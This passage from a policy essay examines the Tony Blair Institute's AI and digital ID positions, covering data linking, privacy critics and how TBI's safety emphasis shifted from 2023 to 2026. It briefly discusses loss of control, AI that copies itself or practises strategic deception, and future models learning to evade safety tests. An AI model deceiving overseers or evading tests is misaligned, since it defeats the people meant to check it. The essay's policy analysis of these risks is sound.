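The evidence supports claims of a serious conflict of interest and unusual access. Several former employees, who were in a position to notice, believe that Ellison's money changed what TBI recommends. But the investigation does not show Ellison or Oracle dictating a recommendation to the British government, and Geoghegan and Bulman do not suggest that anything illegal occurred.

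TBI may soon have a more direct interest. Democracy for Sale's *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* describes TBI's plans to develop AI products. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who has also criticised TBI's proposals on copyright, objected to using AI to make policy because she expects politicians to think through their policies and take responsibility for the consequences.

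### Digital ID and joined-up records

Ellison's advice to unify a country's data also worries privacy campaigners, whoever supplies the database. Digital ID illustrates the concern, although in its simplest form it can protect privacy better than a plastic card. Someone who shows a driving licence to buy wine reveals their name, address and date of birth. A phone could show only that its owner is over 18, without the government learning of the purchase.

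The risk to privacy grows if the system records each check. Starmer's government wanted a record of right-to-work checks so that the Home Office could see which employers were carrying them out. Whitley warned MPs that once a system can keep such records, people will find other good uses for them. Health officials, for instance, might want to know how often someone proves their age to buy alcohol. A future government could turn on record-keeping that the present one had promised not to use, unless the designers had left the feature out.

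Joining the records that departments already hold creates a separate risk. Geoghegan and Bulman report that TBI has recommended linking data from the NHS, the Department for Work and Pensions and HMRC, the tax authority. The linked records could show that someone's earnings had fallen and that they had seen a doctor about depression and claimed a benefit. An adviser could use this information to offer help early, but a fraud investigator could also use it to decide whom to investigate. Access would depend on the law and each official's permissions, both of which governments can change.

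Ruth Ehrlich of Liberty, a civil-liberties organisation, told MPs that automated risk assessments had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for housing benefit fraud, and that some had then struggled to pay their rent. James Baker of the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights campaign group, described migrants in Wales who avoided the doctor because they feared that immigration officials would see their records.

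Baker asked MPs not to confuse digital ID with data sharing, because a government can put a proof of age on someone's phone without merging any databases. That is true of a simple ID, but TBI wants digital ID to link people's records so that software can spot problems early, which requires data sharing too.

Under the safeguards Iosad offered, the data would stay in separate departments, with no "massive central database". Departments would send documents to a digital wallet on the citizen's phone, and the citizen would choose when to share them. People could see what the state held about them and correct it, and outside experts could inspect the published code to check that the wallet wasn't sending information back to the government.

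These are good answers to the worry about recording checks, but they work less well for joined-up records, because software that can search every department's database has access to as much information as it would with a single large one. Citizen control also conflicts with early help. Someone at the start of a mental health crisis is unlikely to open an app and share their medical and benefit records. Searching those records without permission would take control away from the citizen, but requiring permission in advance would miss everyone who refuses. Iosad accepted that any policy involves trade-offs between privacy, convenience and control, and the conflict between control and early help is central to TBI's design.

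A log of who has looked at each record would help protect privacy. Estonia, which TBI cites as a model for this, fined a police officer for checking his fiancée's criminal record. Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, gave MPs the case as an example of abuse, though it also shows that officials can get caught. Baker added that British authorities can lawfully examine some people's information in secret, so a log might not show every search.

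When Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called for digital ID in a joint report, Big Brother Watch (2023) accused them of reviving failed plans for a "database state". That was harsh, since Burt and Hersey reported in *Tony Blair Institute calls for decentralized government-issued digital ID for all* that the proposal was for a decentralised system. In 2025 TBI proposed a "superapp" for every adult. Rebecca Vincent, Big Brother Watch's interim director, said in the group's *Digital ID is a step towards “checkpoint Britain”* (2025) that TBI had admitted that immigration control was only the start and that digital ID would "creep into many aspects of our everyday lives".

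She was right about TBI's ambition, but "creep" suggests that the wider uses would arrive unannounced, whereas TBI has always presented them as the main benefit. The better warning from history is about uses that nobody planned. Carlo told MPs that Britain's wartime identity card had spread to 39 government agencies before Churchill's government scrapped it.

Liberty and the Open Rights Group gave evidence about Starmer's scheme rather than TBI's plans. Neither they nor Big Brother Watch opposes all forms of digital ID. Ehrlich said Liberty could support a voluntary system with firewalls between departments. Baker wanted a choice of wallets and code he could inspect, which is close to part of what Iosad offered. The three groups disagree with TBI most about data linking.

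### Where the British scheme stands

Starmer announced the digital ID scheme in September 2025 and planned to make it compulsory for right-to-work checks by 2029. Almost three million people signed a petition against it, and in January 2026 he dropped the compulsion. The Home Affairs Committee's *Mandatory to manageable* (2026), published in May, found that the government had not thought the launch through properly and had failed to make a convincing case, according to Computer Weekly's *Government digital ID launch was a fiasco, report finds*.

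Burnham's team announced in July that he would scrap the digital ID scheme. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, had expected it to cost about £1.8 billion over three years. His spokesperson said the time and money would go to priorities such as the cost of living (Reuters, *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme*, 2026). Burnham worked on Blair's identity cards as a Home Office minister in 2006.

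The decision removed the universal ID that TBI wants as the base of its system, but separate digital services continue. *Burnham’s move to scrap UK’s digital ID plans earns cheers and criticism* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post, quotes Alan Miller of the campaign group Together, who feared that these services could grow into a "de facto digital ID". Elizabeth Anderson of the charity Digital Poverty Alliance was concerned that a universal ID could have made services harder to reach for some of the people who rely on them most. Her organisation found that one in five adults need someone else's help to use online government services.

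The government has kept its digital wallet. Burt (2026), in *UK guidance indicates only gov't digital ID wallet will get primary credentials*, reported in September that private identity companies would receive only versions derived from the official documents in the wallet. Pubs and shops in England and Wales also gained permission that month to accept digital ID as proof of age. Big Brother Watch (2026) welcomed the extra choice but urged the government to ensure that digital ID did not become compulsory in practice.

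## Does the institute put adoption before safety?

People who argue about AI safety often have different dangers in mind. Some worry about errors, such as software that wrongly stops a benefit payment or works less well for some groups than for others. Some worry about misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into computers. Many who study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, worry about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own objectives and nobody can stop it. A government could deal well with errors and do nothing about loss of control. TBI has made proposals on all three dangers, but loss of control featured much more in its 2023 proposals than in its 2026 case for adoption.

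### What Blair proposed in 2023

In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) warned that badly designed systems smarter than humans might seize "ultimate control". They did not expect companies to prevent this on their own, because competition between them "means that safety is not the priority". Their main remedy was a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel. Its scientists would test the most advanced models, look for ways to contain them, forecast when superintelligent AI might arrive and "help coordinate a slowing-down of capabilities". Companies could at first share details of their models voluntarily, and the law might later require them to. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel, within five years, to be doing roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power, but for AI.

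The report made other strict proposals. Laboratories would disclose any training run that used as much computing power as GPT-4, though the report left open whether the law should require this or only encourage it. Firms that rent out computing power would check who their largest customers were. Governments would discuss international bans on AI that copies itself or practises strategic deception, and perhaps on highly capable agents, which act by themselves instead of advising a person.

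In the same report, Blair and Hague asked for a tenfold increase in the government's planned computing power and a "relatively less regulated" AI industry. These requests conflict less than they seem to, because Blair and Hague thought the government couldn't regulate something it didn't understand and so needed its own researchers and computers. That October, in the Jamaica Observer article *Gov’ts must take steps to harness AI* (2023), TBI said there was "no trade-off between AI safety and progress".

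### How the emphasis changed

The Tony Blair Institute's next big statement, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), was more cautious about regulation. The paper, written jointly with people from industry, academia and civil society, called for a law to make well-resourced frontier developers manage their risks and report on them, building on promises that 16 companies had made at a summit in Seoul. But it also left open which binding requirements, "if any", the government should impose. It recommended that the government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), be independent but not a regulator, because companies might stop trusting it if it became one.

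The 2024 paper judged that current models posed limited risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and national security, and concluded that a restrictive approach was not yet justified. In November 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) described headlines full of AI agents hacking governments and terrorists trying to turn language models into weapons. The 2024 judgement has dated, and anyone who relied on it to argue against restrictions would now have to look at the evidence again.

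By 2026 the Tony Blair Institute was writing mostly about getting AI into use. It endorsed the India AI Impact Summit's aim to "move beyond abstract debates about potential and risk", though it also wanted the summit to show what "safe and useful AI" could do. Its July essay on the "techlash", the public backlash against AI, discussed jobs, energy, privacy, online safety, national security and the power of a few companies, but did not mention loss of control over AI.

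In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, accused developers of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, backed calls to "pace" frontier development. That month TBI published its reports on the AI-enabled state and AI assurance, with a press release headed "Intensifying concerns about AI safety must not stop governments keeping pace with this revolution". Koopman said TBI opposed both letting AI companies go unchecked and stopping development suddenly, and wanted far more independent testing. Blair called AI "simply the thing" and said governments couldn't "protect themselves from AI by ignoring it".

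TBI argues, roughly, that frontier AI will advance whatever any one country does, so a country that holds back will become poorer and less secure without making anyone safer. It concludes that governments should adopt AI and test it properly.

### Will frontier AI advance regardless?

The first step of the argument is right for most countries. If Britain banned the training of large models tomorrow, American and Chinese companies would carry on. The step is much less obviously right for the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, and TBI's September warning was aimed at American leaders as well as British ones. Even a single American state has some leverage. Illinois passed a law in July that will make frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).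 Requiring audits is a national or local policy choice that affects the frontier, even though it doesn't limit development.

The bigger problem is that even if "no country can stop this alone", countries might be able to stop it together. A country that gives up fishing won't save a shared stock of cod if its neighbours keep fishing, which is a reason to negotiate quotas. Blair and Hague reasoned this way in 2023. They wanted bans to be international because dangerous AI would harm people across borders, and they wanted direct talks with China because they assumed that no government wants AI it can't control. In the July 2026 essay, TBI also starts from the fact that no country can stop this alone, but concludes only that each country must take part.

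Joint action still has serious advocates. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek global guardrails against loss of control, though it would need the support of the United States and China. Some developers also treat the pace of AI development as a choice, as Amodei and Altman did when they backed calls to "pace" work on the most advanced models. The laboratories might, for example, agree a series of limits on their models' capabilities and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

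Enforcing such limits would require a good measure of capability. Blair and Hague based their threshold for reporting training runs on computing power, which is fairly easy to measure. But as they pointed out, better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, so a limit set that way would allow increasingly capable models.

There are other reasons for doubt. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that developers should move "as fast as we can" without compromising safety, and dismissed predictions of human extinction by 2030 as unscientific. Leading AI companies might also welcome limits that hold back their rivals. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but cautions against using it to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with China.

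TBI could fairly reply that ministers have to plan for the talks to fail. But they can also try to make the talks succeed, and Blair asked for both in 2023.

### What would holding back cost?

TBI's second step conflates slowing the development of more powerful models with refusing to use AI. Amodei and Altman were talking about the pace of development, while Blair's warning about ignoring AI was aimed at people who would refuse to use it. A benefits office could introduce today's models even if every frontier laboratory paused tomorrow, and TBI counted further progress in AI only in a separate scenario, not in its estimate of £37 billion a year in savings. On TBI's figures, slowing frontier development would leave most of the case for AI in public services intact. It would be a greater setback for a country that hoped to build frontier models itself.

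TBI uses nuclear power as its historical example. It argues that public anxiety and reactive politics after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima led to decades of stagnation, and that the world lost a source of cheap, clean energy. TBI adds that AI "has not had an equivalent moment". But a safer reactor at Chernobyl would probably have done more for nuclear power than bolder politicians afterwards, so the example supports strict safety rules at least as well as it supports confident adoption.

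TBI's criticism of bans on new data centres is more convincing. Such bans may relieve a local electricity grid, as the restrictions around Dublin were meant to, but they do little to make a model safer, because a company can train it somewhere else.

How much delay is justified also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier development, points to the hundreds of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A few years of slower growth would be a small loss by comparison if they are right about the risk, but a large one if the risk is negligible. PauseAI was responding to Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, rather than to Blair, but the argument applies to any plan that treats delay as the main danger.

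PauseAI also took up Kendall's point that five companies control 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. That concentration makes Blair's view of sovereignty look optimistic. In the Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026), he promised that countries which deploy AI widely and negotiate ambitiously for their place in the global system "will not see their sovereignty eroded". A government locked in to one of those companies' models would have less room to negotiate.

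### What can testing do?

AI assurance means independently checking that a system does what its makers claim and is safe enough to use. TBI wants an industry to do this, with auditors, certificates, training and bodies that accredit the testers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* has a similar aim, and also presents assurance as a way to increase confidence and growth.

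Assurance is best suited to catching errors in public services. A tester can run thousands of old benefit claims through a program and see whether it wrongly rejects disabled applicants more often than others. In its July essay, TBI asked for clear standards in welfare, policing, health care and other fields, with "meaningful redress when things go wrong". Blair and Hague had earlier made another useful proposal, a database where people could report problems with AI in the public sector.

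TBI's proposed order for introducing AI is more worrying. It recommends starting with narrow, popular tools that don't require governments to settle hard ethical questions first, then using the resulting "political capital" for deeper reform. Starting small makes sense, but a chatbot that renews parking permits quickly doesn't show that software should decide which families a social worker visits. A government could be tempted to treat public goodwill towards the chatbot as if it did.

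Experts can check before release whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but only if the developer gives them access to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but they think its access has been under threat. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. The 2024 paper proposed putting legal duties on developers while keeping AISI out of enforcement, and considering a new regulator later. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government was still struggling in October to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

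Loss of control is the hardest case for assurance. Blair and Hague recognised that scientists were still working out what to test, and that some tests would have to stay secret so that future models couldn't learn to evade them. Testing a hospital's scheduling software also provides no information about a more powerful model still in training. The tester would need access to that model during development, and someone would need the authority to delay its release after a bad result. TBI's definition of assurance includes developers' practices, so it could cover such work, but the uses TBI lists in July are all everyday ones.

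TBI hopes that good assurance will start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be trustworthy. A hospital choosing between two products may well prefer the certified one. Frontier laboratories are in a different position, because much of the harm from a loss of control would fall on people who never bought anything from them. Blair and Hague's 2023 remark about competition describes their situation better than a "race to the top" does.

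### Is public distrust the problem?

TBI has done more than most advocates of AI to find out what the public thinks of the technology. In 2025, TBI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 3,727 British adults. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025), 39 per cent saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity. MLex's *Twice as many in UK see AI as economic risk* (2025) adds that 59 per cent saw it as a risk to national security. The July 2026 essay reports 45 per cent for risk and 16 per cent for opportunity, but the question was about British society, not the economy, so the two results can't show a trend.

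*What the UK Thinks About AI*, a 2025 paper from the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), argues that low trust carries an "opportunity cost" because it slows useful applications. Its subtitle, *Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption*, invites the objection that TBI sees distrust mainly as an obstacle. Jakob Mökander, TBI's director of science and technology policy, said governments had a legitimate role in "building healthy public attitudes". TBI seems unlikely to count a firm refusal to use AI as a healthy attitude.

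But under TBI's plan, the government would first make AI worthy of trust, through robust safety testing and proportionate regulation, and then run a national programme of outreach, perhaps with lectures and visits to AI laboratories. Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote a guest contribution for the paper. In *New report calls for decisive government action*, Margetts and Mökander (2025) stressed the need to include the public in AI's development. Margetts had also worked on the 2024 proposals for binding duties on developers, according to *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* (Margetts, McBride and Mökander, 2024). So it would be unfair to dismiss TBI's work on trust as public relations.

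The poll supports the testing better than the outreach. Among people who had never used AI, 56 per cent saw it as a risk to society, against 26 per cent of those who used it weekly. TBI calls this an "experience gap", but people who distrust AI are also less likely to try it, so the figures don't show that using it would change their minds. The most common barrier to using AI, which 38 per cent mentioned, was a lack of trust in its output. If that output is sometimes made up, those people are right to be wary, and outreach such as a lecture series won't make it more accurate.

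TBI's 2026 essay calls the public's concerns legitimate, but also states that embracing AI "is not optional". On this view, people can influence how the government uses AI, but not whether it does. Blair and Hague had offered the public a little more influence by suggesting that the government bring citizens together to discuss which public-sector tasks they would find it acceptable to automate.
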